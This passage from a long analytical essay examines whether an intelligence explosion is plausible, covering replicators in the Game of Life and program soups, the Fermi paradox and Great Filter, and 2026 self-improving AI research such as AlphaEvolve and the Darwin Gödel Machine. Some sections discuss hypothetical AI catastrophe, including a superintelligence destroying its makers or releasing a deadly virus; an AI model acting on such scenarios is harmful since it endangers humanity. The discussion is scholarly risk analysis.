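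In the discussion of his post, Flint accepted that trees and bacteria also start small and then reshape large areas, and he saw no fundamental difference between them and a future AI. That makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but it also stretches "AI-like" to include bacteria. I think the hypothesis is probably false if "AI" has its ordinary meaning. Intelligence would matter more if the pattern's surroundings weren't known in advance, because no fixed method could handle every possibility.

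### Experiments on clearing debris

Hobbyists had been trying to clear ash for years before Flint asked his question. A ConwayLife forum thread called *Life inside the game of life* began when one of them noticed that a glider gun, which fires gliders at regular intervals, was clearing a path through the debris around it. To test this, he wrote a program that filled a long diagonal strip at random, let it settle for thousands of steps, and fired gliders into it along a single line.

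In some runs, the gliders cut a narrow path 10,000 cells long. Firing a glider every 200 or 1,000 steps seemed to work, but firing one every 30 or 100 steps did not. At one glider every 200 steps, lengthening the path by one cell took about 20 gliders, or about 4,000 steps. At that speed, a path could cross Flint's grid in about 4 × 10³³ steps, a tiny fraction of the time he allows.

A path just wide enough for gliders is too narrow for a replicator, which needs a clear area to build in. Alternating between two neighbouring lines, with 1,000 gliders on each, seemed at first to widen the path, but in January 2015 the same hobbyist reported that further tests showed it didn't. Paths also became blocked. Some collisions started a crystal, a regular pattern that grew back towards the gun, though other debris often broke it up. Others left an eater, an object that absorbed every glider that followed.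 He had originally calculated that a path could grow to 2.6 million cells before an eater blocked it, but later called this a vast overestimate. He also warned that results varied greatly by chance and that he hadn't applied any statistical tests.

A clearing machine doesn't have to be perfect. Another participant observed that a replicator's numbers will grow if it fails less than half the time. In terms of the multiplication factor *k*, if each replicator tries to make two copies and then stops, *k* is twice the chance that an attempt succeeds, so *k* exceeds 1 when that chance exceeds one half. With ten attempts, a success rate of just over 10 percent would be enough, provided that failed attempts didn't destroy the parent.

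After Flint's post, hobbyists returned to the problem. Dave Greene, who has worked on self-constructing patterns in Life for many years, reviewed their experiments up to October 2021. He wrote that the technology for clearing ash "isn't entirely proven yet" but looked much more likely to work than it had a year before. He thought it would never be foolproof but might be able to draw Flint's face, very slowly, more than 99 percent of the time. Other participants thought clearing a large area was impossible, because every attempt to find out what the ash contains also changes it and makes it grow.

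The search was still going on in 2026. In August, the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* reported a new reaction in which a simple block absorbs two spaceships, which are moving patterns like the glider. A hobbyist had found it while looking for groups of spaceships that could clear ash, and others quickly built it into repeating machines. The reaction was a by-product of the search, not the clearing method they were looking for, so whether any pattern, intelligent or not, can spread reliably through ash in Life remains unknown.

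### Waiting for luck

Nobody has to design a pattern if the random area is large enough to contain it by chance. In a random grid with half the cells on, a particular pattern of *n* cells has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of appearing at any given position. An area of A cells has about A positions, so:

expected number of copies = A ÷ 2ⁿ

The expected number of copies is at least one as long as *n* is no greater than log₂ A. For an area of 10¹²⁰ cells, log₂ A is about 398.6, so the area should contain any given pattern of up to about 398 cells, or roughly a 20 by 20 box. A copy of a 398-cell pattern is far from certain, since the expected number is only about 1.5, but a pattern filling a 19 by 19 box should appear about 200 billion times.

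An area of 10¹²⁰ cells is a square with sides of 10⁶⁰ cells. Flint's grid has sides of only 10³⁰ cells, which reduces the box to about 14 by 14. Both boxes are far too small to hold a computer. A random area would need about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ cells to be expected to contain a given 1,000 by 1,000 pattern once.

Many different patterns might do the same job, so the calculation overstates how hard it is to get one that works. But it also understates the difficulty, because random cells around a working pattern would normally destroy it within a few steps.

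A sparser starting grid would leave more room. Conway thought that living, intelligent patterns would probably emerge after a long time in a large enough random Life grid, and he had in mind a very sparse one, with perhaps one cell in a billion on. But at that density, the chance that a pattern with 13 particular cells on appears at any given position is only about 1 in 10¹¹⁷. Only very small patterns could therefore appear by chance, and anything larger would have to grow out of their collisions.

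An intelligent pattern is far too large to appear by chance in any realistic space, so it would have to develop in stages. Only a small pattern that copies itself with occasional errors would have to appear by chance, and selection could then develop it into an intelligent one. The likelihood of this depends mainly on how small a self-copying pattern can be.

### Self-copying programs from random ones

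Biologists can't easily rerun the origin of life, but researchers can look for the same event in software. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the tradition of von Neumann and Langton, who engineered their replicators, with that of the mathematician Nils Barricelli, who looked for replicators that emerged from populations of simple interacting elements.

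Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, ran the best-known recent experiment of the second kind. They filled a "soup" with 2¹⁷, or 131,072, programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs were in a tiny language with ten instructions, in which a program can overwrite its own code. Any byte that isn't an instruction does nothing. The experiment repeats the following steps:

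1. Choose two programs at random and join them into one of 128 bytes.
2. Run it until it finishes or reaches a time limit.
3. Cut the result in half and return both halves to the soup.

A program can spread through the soup even though nothing rewards it for copying itself. If it happens to write its own code over its partner's, two copies go back into the soup instead of one, and each can do the same again.

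In 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds about 40 percent of the time. In another 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds, they took over just 3 times, so replicators were seldom there from the start. Even when the researchers added a working replicator, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 percent of the time, because other programs often destroyed it first. When the researchers turned off random mutations, takeovers still occurred in about half the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

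#### How much was luck?

Two of the same researchers later revised this conclusion. The 2024 experiment had noticed replicators only when they took over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that recognises a single replicator by running it with random partners and checking whether its code survives five rounds of copying. They could then compare the interacting soup with simply generating programs at random:

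| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, also favouring a byte that helps to line up the copying | 94,000 |

Randomly sampling well-chosen bytes produced a replicator much faster than interaction did. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an especially powerful way to search, at least in this system. The comparison slightly favours random sampling, because people who knew the language chose the bytes in the last two rows. When all bytes were equally likely, interaction was about six times faster than random sampling. A replicator also needs interaction to spread, because it spreads by overwriting other programs.

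The second row also shows that a self-copying program can arise in this language with little luck. One success in 29 million tries corresponds to about 25 bits of improbability, whereas a 64-byte program contains 512 bits. Most of the bytes can take almost any value without stopping the program from copying itself.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no replicators in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long. They wrote a 25-byte replicator in a variant of SUBLEQ, but none arose there either. The chance of getting those exact 25 bytes at random is about 1 in 10⁶⁰, though other sequences might also work. By contrast, one of their versions of the language Forth has a one-byte replicator, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. All these languages can copy data,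 so whether replicators arose probably depended on how short the first working one could be.

#### How common are suitable rules?

In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) looked for copying in all 262,144 automata whose rules have the same form as Life's. In 20,152 of them (7.69 percent), some pattern became steadily more numerous after a random start. This test is loose, because a rule could pass by producing more and more identical debris. Life itself passes, although its random areas settle into ash.

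Yin therefore also tried a stricter test, which placed a pattern alone in an empty grid. The pattern had to multiply there, and removing a single cell had to prevent this at least half the time, which indicates that the pattern's structure caused the copying. An estimated 1.56 percent of the rules pass, or about 4,000, so simple rules that allow copying are uncommon but not extremely rare. One is HighLife, which differs from Life only in that an off cell also turns on if six of its neighbours are on.

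*Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (Yang, 2023) describes a rule called Outlier, under which sparse random cells form clusters that replicate, and these clusters join into larger formations that also replicate. The researcher found the rule through an automated search for this sort of behaviour, and so selected the laws the patterns obey but did not design the patterns themselves.

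#### What happens after the first copy

A replicator that only makes perfect copies of itself is more like a crystal than an intelligence, so it matters most whether selection then produces anything more capable.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a 1970s processor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate, such as a quadratic. A program that got the right answers became more likely to interact with others, but it still had to copy itself. Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and calculate their group's formula.

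The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Replicators with a more compact copying instruction then replaced them, and the number of solved tasks rose. When the researchers removed that instruction from the language, another compact method evolved. It took over consistently when there were tasks to solve, but without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

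The copying method is part of the optimiser here, and the programs changed it as they evolved. This makes the soup a small exception to Yudkowsky's picture of natural selection as a process that its products hardly affect. But an optimiser that can change itself isn't necessarily more powerful than one that can't. In a comparison where the system copied programs automatically and they could not alter the method, the programs solved more of the hard tasks than those in the soup did, partly because they had all 32 bytes free for arithmetic.

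Progress also depended on how the researchers arranged the groups. When programs met partners from the whole population 5 percent of the time, solutions to easy formulas spread and became starting points for harder ones. Large populations that worked on a single formula in isolation solved at most the 15 easiest of the 32 formulas. The researchers chose the tasks and the reward, and Cicala and colleagues note that the 32-byte size limits how complicated solutions can become. The experiment therefore shows copying and simple arithmetic evolving together from random code, but not an open-ended increase in ability.

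The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* starts with an automaton rule under which every pattern dies at once, changes the rule at random, and keeps any change that doesn't shorten the pattern's life or make it endless. This procedure regularly produces elaborate patterns that last for hundreds of steps. But it selects from outside the system for one fixed goal, and it changes the rule itself, as if living things could evolve by altering the laws of physics.

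### The one known case

Life on Earth is the only known example of the whole sequence, in which chemical reactions produced something that copied itself and natural selection then led to people who build computers. The laws of physics must therefore allow an intelligent pattern to arise without a designer, and the ash left by patterns in Conway's Game of Life is not evidence otherwise.

We can infer very little from one example about how often self-replication arises, because only planets where it arose can have observers. Nobody can yet calculate the odds from chemistry either. Cotler and colleagues describe the origin of self-replicating structures on Earth as one of the greatest mysteries in science, and nobody has reproduced it in a laboratory. The software experiments make it less puzzling that copying could begin by accident, but the odds differ so much even between programming languages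 that we can't use them to estimate the odds for chemistry.

The software experiments have also been extremely small. The soup in *Computational Life* takes up eight megabytes, about as much as a few photographs, whereas evolution on Earth has had oceans and almost four billion years. The failure of such a soup to produce intelligence is therefore only weak evidence that simple rules can't.

### Designed and spontaneous seeds

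The designers of a seed AI can write a program far too long to appear by chance, run it on error-correcting hardware in a protected data centre, and supply the electricity. Even if intelligent life were so unlikely that it arose only once, the people it produced could still build such a machine. The case for a designed seed needs evidence that it could keep finding improvements, and random soups provide almost none.

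To judge whether a seed could arise spontaneously, we would need different evidence about how often matter starts to copy itself, how often selection then produces intelligence, and how often that intelligence spreads beyond where it began. A working ash-clearing machine in the Game of Life would be evidence only about the last of these, and only for a universe with Life's rules.

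## Why nothing of the kind is visible in our region of the universe

Even if nothing on Earth has ever been an intelligence explosion, our galaxy has hundreds of billions of other stars. If a species near one of them had built a self-improving machine long ago, we might be able to see the results. In 1950 Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparently huge number of places where intelligent life could arise and the lack of any sign of it. The argument against intelligence explosions goes roughly as follows:

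1. An intelligence explosion would usually produce machines that spread between the stars and reshape matter on a visible scale.
2. The galaxy is old enough for this to have happened and for the results to be visible from Earth.
3. Many civilisations have had the chance to start one.
4. We see no trace of such machines.
5. So intelligence explosions are impossible, extremely rare or invisible.

The 2011 LessWrong post that compared intelligence to a searchlight includes a version of this argument. According to the post, if life on Earth isn't special, even one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should have left traces. Its example is a "paper-clipper", an AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can reach into paper clips. Since nobody has seen one, the post suggests that AI with harmful goals may not be the greatest threat to humanity. The same reasoning would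 count against any intelligence explosion that led to visible expansion, whatever the machine's goals.

Premise 1 is plausible because a machine with almost any ambitious goal can use more matter and energy. In a comment on the blog Slate Star Codex, one of the researchers behind the paper *Eternity in six hours* reported their calculation that self-copying factories could take Mercury apart and build a Dyson sphere from it in 40 years.

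Premise 2 is fairly secure. Haqq-Misra and Baum, in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), put the time needed to spread through the galaxy at 1 to 100 million years, while the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. The probes could also need little energy. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar panels in space could collect in less than a day.

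The strength of the evidence for premise 4 depends on what we look for. Astronomers could detect radio signals like our ordinary ones only within about 60 light years, so a lack of radio signals means little. But *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none where a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that we couldn't miss the evidence if aliens had colonised planets in our solar system.

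Premise 3 is much less certain, and the argument fails without it.

### Two unknowns and one observation

Let N be the expected number of civilisations that arose near enough and early enough for us to see them expand, if they did. Let q be the chance that each one starts a visible expansion. If the civilisations are independent, then:

chance of seeing no expansion ≈ e^(−Nq)

An empty sky therefore tells us only that N multiplied by q is probably small. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that q is 0.5 and that visible expansion is impossible, so that q is 0. How much an empty sky should change their mind depends on N:

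| N | Chance of an empty sky if q = 0.5 | Probability that expansion is possible, after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 49.9% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2 in 10²² | practically zero |

If civilisations are very rare, we should expect an empty sky even if q, the probability that a civilisation goes on to fill the galaxy, is 0.5. But if a hundred have arisen within range, the empty sky makes it almost impossible that q is 0.5.

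Even then, a small q would not show that intelligence explosions are impossible. A civilisation has to survive long enough to build a self-improving machine, the machine has to keep improving, it needs a reason to expand, and the expansion has to be visible. If each of these four conditions had a one in ten chance of being met, q would be 1 in 10,000.

### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) quotes Nick Bostrom's description of it as a "probability barrier". The filter could be one nearly impossible step or several difficult ones.

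The filter could be in our past or our future (Centauri Dreams, 2013). If it is in our past, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, N is small. If it is in our future, many civilisations reach our level but almost none go further, so q is small. Only a filter in our future would count against intelligence explosions, and even then the obstacle might be something else, such as nuclear war.

Other evidence could help locate the filter. Bostrom argues that finding life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth should worry us, because life would then probably be common and the filter would be more likely to come later.

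Some philosophers think our own existence is also evidence. On one view, we should favour theories under which more observers like us exist, and so those under which many civilisations reach our stage. Since we see none that went further, a filter in our future becomes more likely. Katja Grace examined three principles for this kind of reasoning, in work whose abstract appears in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015). She found that all three imply a higher risk of human extinction than people would otherwise estimate, though for one the result depends on the assumptions. The principles contradict one another, so at most one can be right.

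### How many civilisations should we expect?

The usual way to estimate the number of civilisations is the Drake equation:

N = R* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

The Drake equation multiplies the rate at which stars form (R*) by the fraction that have planets, the average number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the length of time a civilisation remains detectable (L). The result, N, is the number of civilisations detectable at the same time, so the number that have ever existed could be far larger.

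Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox arises because people use a single best guess for each factor in the equation. They illustrate this with nine unknown factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2. The average for each is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives each star a one in a billion chance of having a civilisation. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we choose each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the whole product tiny.

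Slate Star Codex gives a simpler example. Suppose God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, but none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues used a very wide range for the rate at which life begins, because nobody knows how it began on Earth. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before considering searches for aliens, they found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

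They then updated these figures with four kinds of evidence, each taken separately:

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 nearby stars | 53% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% |

The evidence is powerful if civilisations can spread between stars, as the last row shows. But in the model, it mostly lowers the estimate of how often life begins. The median fraction of habitable planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 in 10³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilisation stays at about a million years. When one factor is far more uncertain than the others, an unexpected result changes our estimate of that factor most.

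The percentages depend on the width of the range they chose for the origin of life, and a narrower one could be reasonable. But when they combined other researchers' published estimates instead, they still found about a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They say their conclusion would change if the uncertainty about our past covered less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of civilisations that become detectable were also radically uncertain. A critic could say that this fraction is very uncertain, since nobody knows whether a civilisation can spread between stars. Still, the calculation refutes the claim that the galaxy must contain many civilisations.

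### Hard steps

Evolution may have had to pass several "hard steps" to produce us, each of which usually takes far longer than a planet remains habitable. Brandon Carter introduced a mathematical model of these steps in 1983. If there are n hard steps, the chance that all of them occur on a planet within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to produce a civilisation.

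We can't tell how difficult a hard step was from how long it took on the few planets that succeed, as with the lucky lockpickers described earlier. Yudkowsky also gives a version with two locks. The first takes between 0 and 200 hours to open and the second between 0 and 20, with all times equally likely. Among the people who open both within two hours, half spend longer on the first lock and half on the second, although the first takes ten times as long on average.

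Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate how many hard steps there were on Earth from their spacing. Hard steps should divide the 5.4 billion years that Earth is habitable into roughly equal intervals. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. Complex life can survive here for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about four. There is little evidence, so the number is very uncertain, and they use six as a middle estimate.

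In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses hard steps in evolution to explain how intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe without being hard to build. He imagines a step that reduces the number of planets with mice by a factor of 10⁵⁰. Such a step would easily explain why we see no intelligence elsewhere, yet a human engineer might manage it easily. Complex cells and many-celled organisms each took evolution about a billion years, but engineers have had no comparable trouble building complicated machines out of complicated parts.

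Yudkowsky goes further and says that even if evolution needed 10¹⁰⁰ tries to solve a problem, the problem couldn't be that hard in an absolute sense, because evolution is so stupid. This is too strong, because intelligence doesn't help with every search. If only one combination opens a lock and nothing indicates which numbers are right, an intelligent person can do no better than guess. But unlike evolution, we have working examples to learn from. If engineers couldn't work out how to build something like a mouse's brain, they could study real mice.

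He also thinks that any hard step probably came before mice. About 50 million years separate our mouse-like ancestors from us, which is very short for a step that should typically take a good part of a planet's habitable lifetime. If that step did block AI, he would expect many different systems to get stuck at the same point, somewhere below the mouse level.

Hard steps in our past could therefore make N tiny, however high q is. But we can't infer from them whether there is another hard step between human intelligence and an intelligence explosion, because no intelligence explosion has happened on Earth yet.

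### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues also use hard steps to argue that humans arrived surprisingly early. The universe is about 14 billion years old, but the smallest stars can shine for trillions of years. Life is much more likely to complete its hard steps if it has more time, so most civilisations should appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. In their model, more than 99 percent of advanced life would appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

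Their explanation is that the universe will fill up. They describe "grabby" civilisations that expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. If such civilisations will soon control most of space, a species like ours can only appear before they arrive. The model has three unknowns: how often these civilisations begin, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time. Hanson and colleagues fit these to our own date, the empty sky and the history of life on Earth. They conclude that:

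- grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume
- each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies
- we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years

In this model, intelligence explosions could have happened many times without leaving anything for us to see. Our galaxy would be empty because grabby civilisations begin far apart.

The model is less encouraging if civilisations like ours are common, because the more of them there are, the lower each one's chance of becoming grabby (q) has to be. That chance would have to be below about 1 in 10,000 for even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy, and below about 1 in 10 million for one to be active here now.

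The model can't show that fast expansion is possible, since it assumes it. It also depends on treating humanity's date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation. We may appear early for another reason, for example because planets around small stars are bad places for life. Still, the model shows that an empty sky is compatible with a universe where visible expansion happens regularly.

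### Why a fast expansion would be hard to see

The computer scientist Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light would look like a growing sphere. We couldn't see it until its light reached us, and the sphere itself would arrive soon afterwards.

Suppose an expansion starts a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of space, its light takes a billion years to reach us. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the sphere takes 1.11 billion years. We can also ask what share of the expansions whose light has had time to reach us would not yet have arrived themselves. If they start evenly throughout space and time and spread at speed v, the share is 1 − (v/c)³, where c is the speed of light:

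| Speed | Warning before arrival, from a billion light years away | Share not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 88% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

We wouldn't be here to observe the sky if an expansion that prevents civilisations like ours had already arrived, so we could only see those still on their way. If N is 100 and q is 0.5, we would expect 50 expansions. If they spread at 99 percent of light speed, only about 1.5 of them would be visible but not yet here. The chance of seeing none would then be about 23 percent, instead of the 2 in 10²² calculated earlier.

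This calculation takes our existence for granted, which is controversial. Someone couldn't have woken up unharmed if their house had burned down in the night, but waking up is still some evidence that fires are rare in their street. Similarly, if expansions had been common in our galaxy for billions of years, it would be surprising that none had prevented us from evolving. The empty sky is therefore still evidence that expansions are rare, though observer selection weakens it. Observer selection best explains why we see no expansions in distant galaxies, where one might have begun too recently to have reached us.

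A reader of Aaronson's post made the related objection that the Milky Way is only about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation that started here even a few million years before us could already have filled it. The grabby aliens model avoids this problem only because such civilisations are so rare in it that a typical galaxy never produces one.

### Could AI be the filter?

Perhaps civilisations are common but AI destroys them. Bailey (2023) raised this possibility in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, and the radio astronomer Michael Garrett developed it in more detail in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel. A civilisation would therefore face superintelligent AI before it had settled other planets, while one disaster could still kill everyone. AI weapons might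 start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a deadly virus.

Garrett estimates that civilisations would last only 100 to 200 years after they become able to communicate by radio. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, or only one or two. It would then be unsurprising that radio searches have found nothing.

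But an AI that kills its makers may outlast them. The LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") argues that we should be able to see such an AI, or that it would already have wiped us out. Machines spreading across the galaxy would look the same from a distance whether they served the species that built them or had destroyed it. Garrett himself says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that their activities should then be visible.

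AI can therefore explain the empty sky only if it destroys civilisations without leaving any machine that expands. An early nuclear war could do this, and so could a superintelligence that soon destroyed itself, but one or the other would have to happen almost every time. If N is 0.01 × L, as in Garrett's figures, a new civilisation appears about once every hundred years, which makes 50 million over the last five billion years. If 99 percent of them destroyed themselves and their machines, 500,000 would be left. For the galaxy to be empty, the chance that a civilisation starts a visible expansion would have to be no more than about 1 in 50 million.

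It is hard to believe that AI would consistently fail to spread when the species and machines involved had very different histories and goals. Garrett's proposal works better if civilisations are rare for other reasons, but then we don't need AI to explain why we see no sign of them.

### Machines that we can't see

Advanced machines might exist without our noticing them. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, moves from the idea that civilisations die to the idea that they quickly develop technology we can't detect. If a civilisation's technology grows exponentially at a rate α, we can detect it for a time:

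τ = ln(K_max ÷ K_min) ÷ α

K_min is the level at which a civilisation's technology first becomes detectable, and K_max is the level at which it stops being detectable. Garrett assumes that technology improves a millionfold between the two. If it doubles every 25 years, the civilisation is detectable for about 500 years. If recursive self-improvement makes it double every year, this period falls to about 20 years.

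This could explain why we don't hear radio signals, since our own radio emissions have changed greatly within 50 years. It is less convincing as an explanation for why we don't see large-scale engineering. The model assumes that technology above a certain level is invisible, but a machine that uses most of a star's energy must still release waste heat. Garrett accepts that megastructures could remain visible for much longer and recommends looking for their heat.

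In Ivliev's account, machines spread without building anything so conspicuous. Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that rational AI would see little point in large-scale expansion. Ivliev replies that even a cautious AI would have reasons to send out probes, such as scientific observation and keeping copies of its knowledge in case of disaster. Since one civilisation could quietly fill its neighbourhood in about ten million years, he concludes that probably no old, stable civilisation capable of this ever arose close enough to reach us. But nobody has searched the solar system well enough to rule out a few small, inactive probes, so the lack of known probes is weaker evidence than the lack of huge structures.

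Quiet machines could plausibly explain why we see no sign of a few civilisations. If there were millions, this explanation would have the same problem as Garrett's filter, because a single machine that gathered more energy could become visible across the galaxy.

Other recent writers draw stronger conclusions from the lack of visible alien civilisations. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) infers that machines will probably never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. This doesn't follow if civilisations are rare, and unconscious machines could build probes too. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues more carefully that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilisations from growing much beyond our present scale. This argument depends on our not being unique, and Sandberg and colleagues show that we may well be alone in the galaxy.

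### What an empty sky means for an intelligence explosion

The LessWrong post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* points out that AI makes the empty sky harder to explain, because machines could colonise space more easily than living things. If intelligence explosions are possible, q is probably higher, so the empty sky is some evidence against them. Another post, *IABIED and The Fermi Paradox*, discusses Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It asks why, if humanity is almost certain to build a superintelligence that spreads through the galaxy, one built by another civilisation hasn't already arrived.

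Yudkowsky (2023) answered a similar question on Twitter by calling the Fermi paradox "orthogonal to AI issues". Living creatures and superintelligences could both build fast probes, so we have to explain why we see no sign of alien expansion in either case. He recommended the grabby aliens model as the best analysis he had seen.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose it is equally likely that N is 0.01 and that N is 100, and also equally likely that intelligence explosions are possible and that they aren't. If they are possible, let q be 0.5. The effect of an empty sky then depends on what civilisations could do without them:

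| Chance of visible expansion without an intelligence explosion | Probability that explosions are possible, after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 49.9% |

In the first row, the empty sky could mean either that civilisations are rare or that explosions are impossible, so both become more likely. In the second row, each civilisation has a one in ten chance of spreading visibly even without an intelligence explosion, so a hundred civilisations would almost certainly have produced at least one visible expansion. Civilisations must therefore be rare, and the empty sky is almost no evidence about whether explosions are possible.

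The second row seems closer to the truth. Sending slow probes to other stars would be extremely difficult for us, but it doesn't obviously require a mind far beyond the human level, and a civilisation would have millions of years to learn how. Someone who thinks only a superintelligence could do it should give the empty sky more weight as evidence, though even then it would only lower the probability from 50 to 33 percent under these assumptions.

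Astronomers have so far found no remains of other civilisations. If they found the remains of many that had reached our level and gone no further, we would have good reason to think that something stops civilisations there, and an intelligence explosion would look much less likely.

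## How near the AI of 2026 comes to the definition

AI companies now use AI to do AI research, which gives some direct evidence of how much a machine can contribute to its own improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that AI agents at the company put in 3.1 working days for every working day of human research. An agent is a language model that can use a computer and carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

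Under Yudkowsky's definition, machines' work must keep making them better at improving themselves, so a large amount of work by machines is not enough by itself.

### Which part stays fixed

The seed AI Yudkowsky imagined would read its own source code and rewrite it. A language model can't do this in the same way, because its abilities lie mainly in its weights, billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. The training program is tiny by comparison, and reading it reveals very little about how the finished model thinks.

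A model therefore improves AI mainly by helping to train another model. Its own weights stay the same while it works, and any gain comes later, in a successor. This is still recursive if the successor gives better help with the next model. How much of the process remains a protected level, which its products leave alone, depends on the model's job:

- When a model writes training code that a researcher has asked for, people still choose the ideas, and the method of adjusting the weights usually stays the same.
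- When it searches for better algorithms, it can change that method too, but people choose the score that the search tries to raise.
- When people choose the goals of a training run and the run produces the weights, the machine's thinking may change completely from one version to the next, but the machine hasn't chosen the change.

People also decide which projects are worth starting. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list of more than sixty AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to The Decoder. The two companies may just count decisions differently, and the small share made by people could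 include nearly all the important ones.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, searches for algorithms by a kind of artificial selection. As Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a program and a way to score it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. The best versions become the starting material for further changes.

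AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had made the training of one of its own components faster.

This is a feedback loop, but a weak one. If every round cut training time by another 1 percent, it would take 69 rounds to double the speed of training. Novikov and colleagues say each round takes months, so that would take about 17 years if each lasted three months. Faster training also doesn't make a model more intelligent unless someone uses the saved computing time to train a better one. During a search, AlphaEvolve could revise the instructions it gave to Gemini, but Gemini's weights, the selection procedure and the scoring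 method all stayed fixed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) changes itself more directly. It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run tests. The agent edits its own program, and the system tries the new version on programming problems and adds it to an archive. Any working version in the archive can then produce new versions in the same way. Unlike the Gödel machine it is named after, the system relies on tests rather than proofs.

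After 80 rounds, its score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran a version in which the agent that made the changes never improved, and it did worse. This suggests that some of the gain was recursive, with better agents making better changes.

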